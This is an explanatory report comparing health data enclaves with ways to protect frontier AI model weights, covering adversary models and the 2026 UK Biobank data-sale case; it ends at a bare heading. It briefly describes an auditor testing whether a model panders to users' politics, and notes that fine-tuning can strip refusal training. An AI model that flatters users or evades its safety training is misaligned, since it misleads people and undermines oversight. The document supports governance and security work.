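# Health data enclaves as a model for protecting frontier AI weights: how the expected attackers differ

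## What are health data enclaves and model weights, and why compare them?

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a controlled computing environment where approved researchers analyse sensitive data without removing the records. A TRE that holds health data is a health data enclave. Britain has many, including OpenSAFELY in England, the SAIL Databank's platform in Wales and Genomics England's research environment. In the United States, the National COVID Cohort Collaborative runs one for Covid-19 research.

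Many of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models keep the models' weights secret. Weights are the learned numbers that hold a trained model's abilities, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Outside researchers still have good reasons to study weights, so writers on AI governance have become interested in health data enclaves, which proved a workable answer to a similar-looking problem in health research. Whether enclaves would also work for weights depends a good deal on who might try to break in.

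### One study, from application to release

An epidemiologist who wants to know whether a common blood-pressure drug raises the risk of kidney failure starts by filling in an application form. In *Building Trusted Research Environments* (2021), the UK Health Data Research Alliance, a group of organisations that hold health data, says the form should cover the methods, funder, ethics approvals and period of access, and include a plain-language summary for the public. Patients or other lay people take part in the decision, which depends on whether the work is appropriate and could benefit the public. Approved projects go on a public register.

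The next controls apply to the researcher. At UK LLC, an enclave for long-running British population studies, researchers must take "safe researcher" training and pass an exam set by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). They and their institutions also sign contracts. Under the Alliance's suggested terms of use, researchers promise not to share a login, to report any security weakness instead of exploiting it, and not to attempt re-identification, which means working out whom an unnamed record describes.

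The enclave's design determines what the epidemiologist sees after that. Genomics England offers a virtual desktop, which shows the screen of a computer inside the enclave. Researchers can use it to browse individual records but cannot copy anything out. Staff have already removed names and other direct identifiers from these records.

OpenSAFELY never shows researchers the patient records. It uses code-to-data access, in which the researcher sends code to where the data sit and receives only results. The platform generates dummy data in the right format, and the researcher uses it to write and debug the analysis. The code must then go on GitHub, a code-sharing website, before it can run on real patient data, according to the *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) from the Bennett Institute at Oxford, which develops the platform. Once the researcher submits the job, the system runs it against the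 real records, and a public dashboard logs who asked for what and when. The Alliance notes that debugging is harder when you cannot look at the data, but the log is exact, whereas nobody can perfectly record what an analyst did on a virtual desktop.

Tables and graphs wait in a holding area called the airlock before they can leave. There they go through output checking, a review of every file a researcher wants to take out. According to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025), both checkers must be satisfied before they release anything. If they are not, the researcher has to explain, withdraw the file or run the job again with different controls. A typical concern is a table cell that covers so few people that a reader could guess who they are. Once files are released, NHS England, which controls the data, must approve publication. The work is slow and careful, but people do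 it at some scale. The Bennett Institute (2025) counted more than 10,000 job requests and more than 5,000 released files from the 50 projects in its pilot programme for outside users.

### The Five Safes, and the practice they replaced

Most TREs organise all this around a framework called the Five Safes. It dates from 2003, when the ONS wanted a way to describe its own secure laboratory for confidential data. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, give it as five questions, which in slightly plainer words are:

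- **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe people:** can the data owner trust these researchers to behave appropriately?
- **Safe data:** how easily could the records themselves give someone away?
- **Safe settings:** does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- **Safe outputs:** do the published results reveal anything about an individual?

The epidemiologist has encountered all five. The form covered the project, the exam and contract covered the person, and the removal of names covered the data. The virtual desktop or job system was the setting, and the airlock covered the outputs. Desai and colleagues stress that "safe" is a matter of degree. A data owner can accept a lower score on one question and ask for a higher one on another, as long as the overall arrangement is acceptable.

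Before TREs, a data custodian who approved a project would usually send an extract to the research team, who analysed it on their own systems. HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, calls this the "data release" model in *Trusted Research Environments*. After sending the extract, the custodian had to rely on other people's systems and on how carefully they handled the data. Desai and colleagues mention CDs of data that were lost in the post or in badly chosen storage. In 2020 a green paper from the Alliance marked a decisive turn towards having analysts work on data where it is held.

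Security was only part of the reason for the move from data release to enclaves. The Alliance also wanted to gain public trust and avoid the cost of copying very large genomic and imaging files. The move was not a response to spies stealing data on CDs, and HDR UK notes that data release is not necessarily less secure.

### What weights are, and who needs to touch them

The weights (or parameters) of a language model are the numbers that determine how it calculates an answer from a prompt. They are set during training and stored in files, and a copy of those files works as well as the original.

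Most outside testers have no access to a model's weights. Miles Brundage and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the typical third-party evaluation has "black-box" access, meaning the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish this from two broader kinds of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the defence think tank RUSI. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the internals or permission to retrain the model a little, and "white-box" access covers everything, including the weights.

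A fair amount of research needs only black-box access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed the literature and interviewed twelve researchers, and found that tests of what models can do mostly relied on prompts and answers. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, needed the most access. Its methods often have to change the model's internals as well as read them. One interviewee said that for such work, at the current level of understanding, "you'd need everything".

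*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) gives an example of how access to a model's internals helps an auditor who suspects that the model panders, telling conservatives one thing and liberals another. With prompts alone, the auditor can look for a pattern in the answers, but finding none proves little about the prompts nobody tried. An auditor with access to the internals can also train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal representations. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

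Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, lets safety testers find out what it would do for someone who had stolen it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training. Testers also look for inputs that make a model fail, and they search much more efficiently when they can use the weights to calculate how to alter an input.

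These people need somebody to run a computation on the weights, but they don't need a copy, much as the epidemiologist needs a table and not the patients' files. This is why code-to-data access looks so attractive. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get unrestricted access to a mock model, develop their tests on it, and then submit the tests to run on the real one. The mock model plays the same role as OpenSAFELY's dummy data. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) describes a similar scheme that the US Census Bureau has run for an income survey, in which researchers wrote their programs on a synthetic file, and the Bureau ran them on the confidential one and reviewed the output.

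At least one trial has involved an AI developer. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They used a "secure enclave" in the hardware sense, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The design kept the weights from the institute and the institute's biology questions from Anthropic, and the evaluation itself took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that the model was an open-source stand-in, so the trial showed that the system runs but gave nobody a reason to attack it.

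Some proposals cite health research by name. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, as patterns for giving vetted researchers access to powerful models. However, it first suggests letting those researchers download the weights, which is closer to the old data release model than to an enclave. For wider research use, it suggests sandboxes that withhold the raw weights. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends TREs for training AI on hazardous biological data. It cites the health platforms as evidence that the approach scales, but concedes that they have not had to handle large AI training runs.

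### Adversary models and the mismatch

An adversary model states which attackers a system should stop, and what resources, access and aims those attackers have. Without one, it is hard to judge whether a precaution is any good. *Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020) uses the example of a cyclist who wears a helmet and a bright jacket, checks the lights and the bell, and knows how to ride. You might call this cyclist safe on an empty road. But the greatest danger is a driver who is drunk or looking at a phone, and the bell does nothing against that driver. Whether the same equipment keeps the cyclist safe therefore depends on who else is on the road.

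In their standards, cryptographers rate a key length as secure until a certain date against a certain level of attacker. Culnane and colleagues complain that the Five Safes framework contains nothing comparable.

The strongest case against copying health enclaves for AI starts with the claim that their designers had in mind an approved user who makes mistakes, cuts corners or gets curious about a neighbour. The Alan Turing Institute's tiered design is a partial exception. Desai and colleagues thought hostile use of official statistics was a serious consideration only where anyone could get the data over the open internet. Enclave designers wanted to avoid exposing individuals, and the UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Trusted Research Environments* (2020) quotes the ONS's promise to the public that "you will never be identified".

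Frontier weights may attract bribed staff, professional intruders and intelligence services, up to the top of the five-step scale on which the research organisation RAND ranks attackers. Training and contracts work on people who want to keep their access and their careers, but a foreign service has no career at stake and can use the login of someone who passed the exam. An output checker trained to spot small cells in a table has no particular reason to notice stolen numbers hidden in a graph. Culnane and colleagues argue that a remote enclave is "only secure if the user chooses to abide by the security mechanisms", since a determined user could record the screen. On this view, the enclaves' good record among honest researchers is almost no guide to how they would do against thieves. Copying them could even make matters worse if that record reassured a developer enough to let in outsiders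 it would otherwise have kept out.

This is a serious argument, but there are two replies to it.

One reason to compare them is that some controls work against any attacker. Culnane and colleagues themselves acknowledge that if a file is not on the researcher's machine, nobody can get it by stealing or hacking that machine, which is as true for a spy as for a burglar. The comparison may also be supported by a similar design that began with the strongest attackers in mind. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), named after the level of defence meant for the most capable states, places interpretability, fine-tuning and other work on weights inside isolated "weight enclaves", which run only authorised software and limit how much data can leave. This broadly resembles a health data enclave, though the two may differ greatly in how strong their protections are.

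The other reply is that carelessness and insiders (people with legitimate access who misuse it) threaten weights too. Hurel and colleagues list accidental exposure alongside theft by states and competitors, and give Meta's LLaMA model as an example. In February 2023 Meta distributed LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak did not require an intelligence service. Meta had in effect used the data release model, approving the researchers and then sending them the file, nearly three years after British health research had begun to move away from it. An ordinary health enclave, though not designed to stop spies, would have kept the file on Meta's servers.

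## Whom were health data enclaves built to stop?

*Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) sorts research projects into five tiers of sensitivity and recommends controls for each. The scheme, published by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, starts from the UK government's security classes and covers commercial and government data as well as health records. For the upper tiers, it is unusually explicit about the expected attackers.

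| Tier | What it holds | Main worry | Government class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open data, ready to publish | Someone has filed sensitive data here by mistake | None given |
| 1 | Data the team means to publish later | A rival team gets an early look | None given |
| 2 | Records without names, where reviewers are confident that nobody could put the names back | Workaround breach, or misplaced confidence about the names | OFFICIAL |
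| 3 | Personal data, and nameless records where reviewers are less confident | Hacktivists, journalists, competent lone hackers, most criminals | OFFICIAL–SENSITIVE |
| 4 | Personal data that could put people in danger, and data that states or serious criminals are likely to go after | States and organised crime, perhaps inside the project team | SECRET |

Patient records without names therefore belong in Tier 2 or Tier 3, and identifiable records belong in Tier 3 unless disclosing them could endanger someone. Arenas and colleagues expected most datasets to need Tier 3 or lower.

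### Colleagues, criminals and spies

A workaround breach happens when a well-meaning researcher evades a security rule to make work easier, for instance by copying a dataset onto a laptop. Arenas and colleagues knew their users had the technical skill to do this easily. They partly blamed institutions, whose needless restrictions wear people out until they see security as an obstacle. Their remedies were training and "inconvenience barriers", which discourage workarounds even if a determined person could get past them. At Tier 2, for example, the rules forbid researchers to copy and paste data out of the enclave, but the software allows it.

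They also warned that putting data in too high a tier makes it less safe, because frustrated researchers find ways round the controls. This is good advice for managing legitimate users, but it has little bearing on thieves, because more convenient controls don't reduce a thief's interest in the data.

Arenas and colleagues considered the step up to Tier 3 the most significant in the scheme. Here the software does block copy and paste. Researchers connect from computers that the institution manages, in offices with controlled entry, and the data provider has to approve each new team member. The designers expected real break-in attempts at this level as well as careless users. But they expected attackers "with bounded capabilities and resources", and explicitly excluded states and highly capable organised crime groups. An enclave for patient records that follows this pattern should keep out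 a competent hacker, though its designers never promised that it would keep out an intelligence service.

Tier 4 does cover states. The designers also thought the risk of hostile actors joining the project team becomes significant at this tier. That sounds much closer to the problem of protecting frontier weights, and it is the best evidence in the British documents that anyone planned for spies.

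Tier 4's controls are less impressive than its description. Arenas and colleagues summarised their recommendations under twelve headings, and only physical security differs between Tiers 3 and 4. Tier 4 researchers must work in a secure room, on computers fixed to the desks, and leave their phones outside so that they cannot photograph the screen. This is a sensible precaution against a spy on the team, but the same two people approve a new researcher at both tiers, and the summary adds no background check for Tier 4. They also advise reconsidering whether to do a project at all if anyone involved suspects that its data might belong in Tier 4. Tier 4 looks more like a label for projects that most universities should avoid than a finished design for stopping states.

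One of the assumptions Arenas and colleagues made applies to any attacker. They told designers to assume that adversaries know what data an enclave holds and how it protects that data, because universities have to be open about their research.

### The motivated intruder

British data protection law uses another hypothetical attacker, the "motivated intruder". An organisation that wants to treat data as anonymous must ask whether such an intruder could work out who is in it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the tribunal that hears information rights appeals both use this test.

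According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, organisations should assume that an intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will ask around and perhaps advertise for people who know something. Likely sources include church records, genealogy websites and AI chatbots. The regulator's examples of intruders are investigative journalists, estranged partners, stalkers, industrial spies and researchers who want to show that the anonymisation is weak. It does not list intelligence services.

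The regulator has made this attacker stronger over time. The first version of the test, in a 2012 code of practice, assumed an intruder who would not commit crimes and had no specialist equipment or skills, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *ICO publishes anonymisation code of practice*. Another law firm's summary, Hunton's *UK ICO opens public consultation draft anonymization code practice*, explains that the draft code had set the standard somewhere between a fairly inexpert member of the public and a specialist. In its current guidance, which is under review because of a 2025 change in the law, the ICO wants organisations whose data would be valuable to an intruder to consider one who uses specialist equipment or breaks the law to get it.

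Even this stronger intruder is trying to identify people. The test is whether someone could connect a record to a real person with a degree of certainty, so a lucky guess does not count. It mainly tests the data, and only indirectly the building or network that holds them. The ICO does tell organisations to consider hacking and rogue employees, but as ways an intruder might get hold of records before trying to identify people. A foreign service that copied an entire enclave but identified no one would not count as a successful intruder under this test. A thief of model weights succeeds just by copying them.

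Privacy International's *ICO publishes the Anonymisation Code of Practice* criticised the 2012 code, pointing out that with NHS data the "intruder" might well be someone to whom a government body had given or sold the records, and so an approved user.

### Are approved users malicious?

Felix Ritchie, an economist who founded the ONS's secure research facility and helped write the Five Safes, has argued for more than a decade that they are not. His argument matters here because he helped develop the enclave model and bases his argument partly on records of what users did.

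Ritchie is arguing against statisticians, whose research on disclosure control (publishing data without exposing individuals) usually assumes an intruder with almost unlimited time and an outside database that covers many of the same people. In *User-centred threat identification for anonymised microdata*, Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie looked at eleven papers from a leading journal in the field and found that eight referred to an intruder, adversary or attacker. They thought this assumption was convenient for comparing mathematical methods but a poor guide to running a data service, since they knew of no case in which an accredited researcher had behaved like that.

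They offered figures from one controlled facility, which recorded three deliberate breaches of the rules and about ten honest mistakes over ten years and some 6,000 visits. Managers of similar services around the world told them this was normal. In the worst case they describe, a group of researchers found a flaw in the controls and spent months downloading a dataset piece by piece because it was more convenient to have it on their own desktops. This was a large workaround breach, and the controls did not stop the researchers from finishing it.

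More broadly, Ritchie and Welpton reported in *Addressing the human factor in data access* that fifty years of data access had produced no evidence of malicious misuse by accredited researchers. Accidents were regular, as were breaches by people who wanted to save themselves effort. Ritchie and Welpton explained the lack of malicious misuse by arguing that researchers who need data for future papers have a strong reason to protect the system that supplies it. They conceded that the incentives would be different if researchers needed data only once.

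Ritchie and Welpton describe how two British facilities built their security on this idea. Staff told researchers openly that continuous monitoring was impossible. One of the facilities, the UK Data Service's Secure Lab, had only a few staff for about 600 researchers. Staff also warned that one person's foolishness could cost everyone their access, and they rewarded people for owning up to mistakes. Researchers did admit to mistakes, and occasionally they reported each other. From conversations with other managers, Ritchie and Welpton estimated that the two facilities cost between a tenth and a third as much to run as comparable ones elsewhere.

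These designers knew about malicious intruders and looked for them among their users, but chose to plan for careless users instead. When Hafner and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a European business survey, they could leave almost all the figures unchanged. The previous method had altered every value of every continuous variable, while theirs altered under 1% of the values of just one variable.

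This evidence covers only accredited users whose breaches somebody noticed. Hafner and colleagues accept that successful malicious breaches may have gone undiscovered, but call this "theoretically true but not practically helpful". That attitude is reasonable for a business survey with little resale value, but less so if the attacker is an intelligence service, which will try hard not to be noticed.

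There were also too few visits to rule out rare attacks. Even if staff would have caught every malicious visit, and there were none in 6,000, the usual statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate at anything up to one visit in 2,000. That rate is acceptable for an enclave that holds business surveys, but a single malicious visit might be enough to lose a model's weights for good.

Ritchie and Welpton did not claim that their approach would work everywhere. They noted that a shop's loyalty-card data have commercial value, and that a defence ministry may face cyber-attacks however well it trains its staff. A frontier AI developer has both problems. In a more recent article, *The UK Biobank breach shows the need for data management training*, Green and Ritchie repeat that failures of data governance rarely come from dramatic cyber-attacks and more often come from ordinary behaviour. They wrote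 it after a seller had offered UK Biobank data online in China, a fairly serious consequence of ordinary behaviour.

### What the SATRE standard takes for granted

Ritchie's work explains what some of the founders believed. SATRE, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments, is the best source for what British operators now ask of each other. Operators and other specialists wrote this specification, and anyone who builds or assesses a TRE can use it. DARE UK's *SATRE 2.0 is here* reports that the second version adds requirements for enclaves whose operators want them to work together, and it lists NHS data custodians among the intended users.

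Each item in SATRE is mandatory, recommended or optional, and this grading gives a fair idea of the expected attacker. An operator must:

- stop users copying data out through the clipboard
- block connections to the internet by default
- require a second proof of identity at login
- encrypt stored data
- have a process for security updates
- put every output through disclosure control.

Penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, are only recommended. Physical protection and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how, are optional. The security chapter of the first version, SATRE's *Computing technology and Information Security*, did not list threat modelling.

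An operator must have a way to score risks, but it could meet every mandatory requirement without deciding whether its attackers are bored students or a foreign army.

The security requirements describe attackers no more specifically than as "malicious actors", who might photograph a screen, and the control against that is optional. Operators must prevent unauthorised transfers of data "to a reasonable extent", but according to the guidance a user could still take pictures of the screen. That standard is probably enough to stop a colleague who is tempted to take a short cut.

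Enclave designers mostly rely on general IT security to stop outsiders from breaking in. Arenas and colleagues assumed that any institution using their tiers already had a data centre that complied with ISO 27001, as well as the basic protections in Cyber Essentials Plus. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, under which an organisation assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match. Cyber Essentials Plus is a British scheme that tests for defences against common internet attacks. SATRE gives both as examples of accreditation, along with the NHS's Data Security and Protection Toolkit, which checks organisations against the health service's data security standards.

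These standards are worthwhile and would make theft harder for an ordinary burglar, but an organisation can meet all three without having planned for an attack by an intelligence service.

SATRE's *Health Informatics Centre Trusted Research Environment (HIC-TRE), University of Dundee* records how a working enclave assessed itself against the specification. The centre cites ISO 27001, the NHS toolkit and the Scottish charter for such enclaves as evidence for many requirements. It admits that one dedicated person is not enough for information governance, especially with new technologies such as AI. It does not install security updates for users' software automatically because, it says, a firewall surrounds the workspaces. That is a fair defence if the likely attacker is outside the firewall.

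### When a researcher asks to take a model out

Researchers also train machine-learning models inside health enclaves and then want to export them. This is the closest that enclaves come to handling model weights, so what the staff look for matters.

A trained model can retain traces of the patient records it learned from, and Arenas and colleagues advised treating such a model as personal data until an expert had reviewed it. The Health Informatics Centre's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* explains that Dundee may test for these traces with a membership inference attack. Most models are more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones, so if a tester enters a person's record and the model's confidence is unusually high, the record was probably in the training data. If everyone in the training data had the same disease, this also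 reveals the person's diagnosis.

*Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, from Dundee's Health Informatics Centre, sets out a two-part procedure. A risk assessment checks that researchers understand the dangers and have the right documents, and then a technical review examines the model. The centre can refuse to release the model, and its staff promise to use it only to check for disclosure risks and data security.

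This procedure does not measure whether the file is worth stealing. That is appropriate for a health enclave, because the researcher made the model and is supposed to leave with it. But the same rule would be wrong for frontier weights, because a model that had memorised nobody's data would pass and be released through the airlock, however dangerous or expensive it was.

Other British documents leave operators a little more room to keep a model inside. Under the Turing Institute's scheme, every output gets a fresh classification, and the tiers take account of commercial and national security sensitivity. A referee could in principle keep a valuable model inside on those grounds, although Arenas and colleagues' stated worry about neural networks is that they might leak personal information. SATRE mentions commercial risk as one reason to check outputs. It also allows operators to refuse to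 release files that a person cannot check by hand, such as binary files and very large numeric ones. A file of model weights is usually both, so an operator who took that option would keep weights inside, though for a different reason than an AI developer would.

### States as applicants

American authorities have been much more direct about foreign states. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, controls access to large collections of genetic and health data, including dbGaP. In January 2025 it began requiring approved users to confirm that their computer systems met NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. In April it barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access repositories. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea,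 Cuba and Venezuela.

A Justice Department rule on the same six countries took effect that month. It restricts transactions that would give them, or people and companies with close ties to them, access to sensitive data on large numbers of Americans. The threshold is more than 100 people for human genomic data and more than 10,000 for personal health data. The rule applies even if the seller has removed the names or encrypted the data, whereas good anonymisation is enough under the motivated intruder test. The department feared that a hostile state could re-identify people in the data and use what it learned for espionage or blackmail.

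These measures show that health research has given some thought to states, but they mostly deal with a state that asks for access. NIH's ban works on an institution that applies and gives its real address. The Justice Department's rule works on a buyer, supplier, employee or investor who signs a contract. It bans some of these deals and allows others if the American company follows security requirements designed to keep the foreign party away from the data. Neither measure does much to stop a hacker who never applies for access or signs a contract.

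NIH's security standard does cover break-ins, which matters because many approved users download the data to their own institutions' systems. But the standard is a baseline. The US standards agency publishes a supplement, SP 800-172, with extra protections against "advanced persistent threats", its term for skilled and well-resourced attackers who keep trying over a long period. NIH did not require the supplement. Its rules name hostile states as possible applicants for access, but therefore protect against break-ins by those states only at the level meant for ordinary sensitive information.

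A hostile actor could also be on the project team, a possibility that worried the Turing Institute's designers at Tier 4. A foreign intelligence service that recruited an approved researcher at an American university would not have to get past NIH's ban, because the application would come from an American address.

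## Who has actually taken data out of health research platforms?

The best-documented case of people taking data from a health research platform to sell involves UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 British volunteers. Researchers around the world can apply to study the data. The case began with approved projects at Chinese hospitals, and in April 2026 sellers offered UK Biobank records on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned website where people sell to each other.

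The charity's board appointed an oversight committee to investigate, and UK Biobank published the committee's report in June (UK Biobank, 2026). The inquiry was internal but fairly frank. Three of the members were trustees. The other two were outsiders who already sat on the charity's information governance committee, one of them a former chief scientific adviser for national security. The oversight committee also hired an independent risk expert.

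### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026, someone who asked to stay anonymous emailed UK Biobank to warn that its data were for sale. The committee presumes the sender was a researcher in China. Over the next three days, staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free, but three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers.

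Staff posed as buyers to one seller, who sent them screenshots. UK Biobank can use the codes that replace volunteers' names to identify the project that received the data, so a screenshot could be enough to trace a listing to that project.

One listing offered UK Biobank tables covering all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses. Staff traced it to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher told UK Biobank that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a registered colleague's credentials, exported data and put them up for sale.

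Tongji Hospital gave a very similar account of another listing, blaming a temporary employee, also unregistered, who had accessed the platform through a registered researcher's account. The hospital said it had inspected the person's storage devices and found no other UK Biobank data.

The remaining listing offered code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot containing identifiers from a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital ran with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, reviewed a dataset and told UK Biobank that it was not the one the Beijing project had received. UK Biobank checked a copy and found that it had supplied those data to a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's identifiers came to be in the screenshot.

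UK Biobank banned all four hospitals whose projects it had initially linked to the listings, though it may reconsider the bans on the two in the confusing case. On 25 April another anonymous informant reported MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. Staff could not conclusively tie the informant's sample to any project, but they traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University.

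Alibaba took the listings down with help from the British and Chinese governments. Ian Murray, a British technology minister, told Parliament that nobody was thought to have bought the data (Hallam, 2026, *UK: Health data listed for sale on Alibaba in China*). This is only moderately reassuring, because the sellers were willing to hand over data to people who asked. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of volunteers' records from the Tongji listing, and the researcher in Beijing apparently got a dataset from a seller too.

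### How the records left

UK Biobank had officially stopped most downloads nearly two years earlier. It had used the data release model since 2012. It opened a cloud platform to all its researchers in 2021, and from mid-2024 it required them to do nearly all new work there. By the end of August 2024, the platform marked every data file that UK Biobank supplied as non-downloadable.

Researchers still had to export their results, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves. The committee believes that the people behind the listings altered volunteers' records and then exported the altered files as if they were results. Neither staff nor software checked the contents of files before export, so a table with one row per volunteer could leave the platform just as a graph could. The company that runs the platform looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

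UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would not go on the platform until output checking was in place. It was already buying an automated system, because it estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Meanwhile, the records already on the platform stayed available without checks. In March 2026, a month before the tip-off, the privacy campaign group medConfidential pointed out in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to lack output checks.

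The charity also considered that it followed the Five Safes. The committee's summary of the charity's approach lists a review of researchers' publications under "safe outputs". That review could catch a paper that revealed too much about someone, but only long after the researcher had taken the files out. An organisation can evidently answer all five questions without having an airlock. The government's new guidance on human genomic data, published alongside the committee's report, also focuses on the Five Safes, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

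Registration failed in a different way. UK Biobank ran background checks on researchers who applied and made them take training, but the postgraduate and the temporary employee never registered and instead used the accounts of colleagues who had. The committee did not establish whether those colleagues lent their logins or had them stolen. If they lent them, they committed a familiar kind of workaround breach, and they may not have known that the borrowers meant to sell the data.

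### What the committee could not verify

UK Biobank could confirm from its own systems that the records on offer were genuine and that it had supplied them to particular projects. It also knew that the platform had no output check and that its own searches for exposed data had missed the listings.

For the rest, including who used whose account and whether the hospitals deleted their copies, the committee relied heavily on what the hospitals and lead researchers told it, with "limited opportunity for independent verification". Their accounts may well be true, but a hospital facing a ban has an obvious interest in blaming one junior person who has already confessed, and the committee could not rule out that this had happened.

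It knew even less about the sellers, and did not know their standing, their motives or who stood to benefit. Money is the natural guess at a motive, since they put the data up for sale, but it is only a guess. The data regulator's criminal investigators opened an inquiry on 29 April into whether a third party had committed an offence.

UK Biobank might be able to resolve some of this from the platform's logs. By June it had received archived logs going back to mid-2024 and begun to review them, but the committee warned that they might be incomplete. The committee gave no dates for the exports, so it is unclear how long the sellers had the records before anyone noticed.

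As far as the committee could tell, hacking played no part, and UK Biobank worked to get news outlets that had used the word "hacked" to correct it. The committee still called for an immediate outside review of UK Biobank's defences, because state, "quasi-State" and other attackers had broken into healthcare organisations elsewhere. It also recommended a dedicated security team, which UK Biobank apparently did not have.

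### Has the platform reopened?

UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April 2026, at the government's request. It stopped analyses that were still running and emailed 28,582 researchers to say it expected to reopen it in early May.

At that point, Rory Collins, the chief executive, told volunteers that the charity would strictly limit the size of files leaving the platform and monitor exports daily. A size limit would have made it much harder to take the whole dataset at once, but someone patient could still have taken it in pieces, as the researchers who spent months downloading a dataset from a different facility had done. The committee's report went further and called for the platform to stay shut until it had an output checking system, manual or automatic.

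In a later notice to researchers, *UKB-RAP: phased data access from September* (Collins, 2026), the chief executive set out three stages:

- At first, researchers could work on the platform but take nothing out.
- Later in 2026, staff would check results by hand, with limited capacity.
- By early 2027, an automated system would let researchers take out all their results.

The timetable in the committee's report was slower for the last stage. The software that decides which files may leave was due between April and June 2027.

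The charity set further conditions in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* Outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security, and the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied. Institutions also had to be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of old data. New controls would limit downloads, as well as uploads from untrusted sources.

The platform had not reopened by the end of September. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had found the platform met its security requirements, but the charity was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published on 13 November. The most recent sign of progress is a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026),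 which refers to a "staged reopening". This suggests that researchers are regaining access or soon will be, but it does not confirm that access has resumed.

If the first stage goes ahead as planned, the platform will be stricter for a while than most TREs, which let checked results out. It won't be much use to a doctoral student who needs a graph for a thesis, and some users had already written to UK Biobank about deadlines they had missed or might miss.

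### Accidents on GitHub

Researchers accidentally exposed UK Biobank data for years before anyone tried to sell it. Journals often require authors to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded volunteers' records along with the code. Collins (2026) told volunteers in March that UK Biobank had first found such a case in 2022 and found more as journals encouraged more researchers to share code.

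On 14 March 2026 *The Guardian* reported that UK Biobank health data had been accidentally published online dozens of times. One dataset held millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. By then UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal notices asking for data to be taken down from GitHub.

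Collins said the exposures were unintentional and involved a small proportion of the more than 20,000 approved scientists. The charity responded with compulsory training, daily automated searches of code websites and a tool that scans code for volunteers' data. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* made the tool compulsory from 30 April 2026 for anyone posting code on GitHub, and required researchers to register their accounts on such sites.

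These files did not contain volunteers' names, but *The Guardian* found one volunteer's records by matching them to details she had agreed to provide. Collins argued that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, took the opposite view of the general risk and accused the charity of playing down the exposures. They are right that many people's details are known to someone else, such as an ex-husband who remembers the date of an operation.

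Most of this trouble goes back to the years before August 2024, when about 1,500 institutions were free to download records. About 700 of them had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies after their contracts ended, and another 200 or so were exempt from the newer restrictions. The committee recommended audits to get old copies deleted, but an audit can only check the copies that an institution admits to having, and anyone could have copied files while they were on a public website. In *Biobank's (April) Breach in Context*, medConfidential argues that the charity does not know who has the data.

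In 2024, undercover footage obtained by an anti-racism group showed members of a "race science" network saying they had got hold of UK Biobank data. Digital Health's *UK Biobank refutes claim that 'race science' group accessed data* (2024) reported Collins's reply that an investigation had found no evidence of data being available to unapproved researchers. Either claim would have been hard to prove because so many copies of the data were outside the charity's control.

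### Break-ins at a hospital group and an insurer

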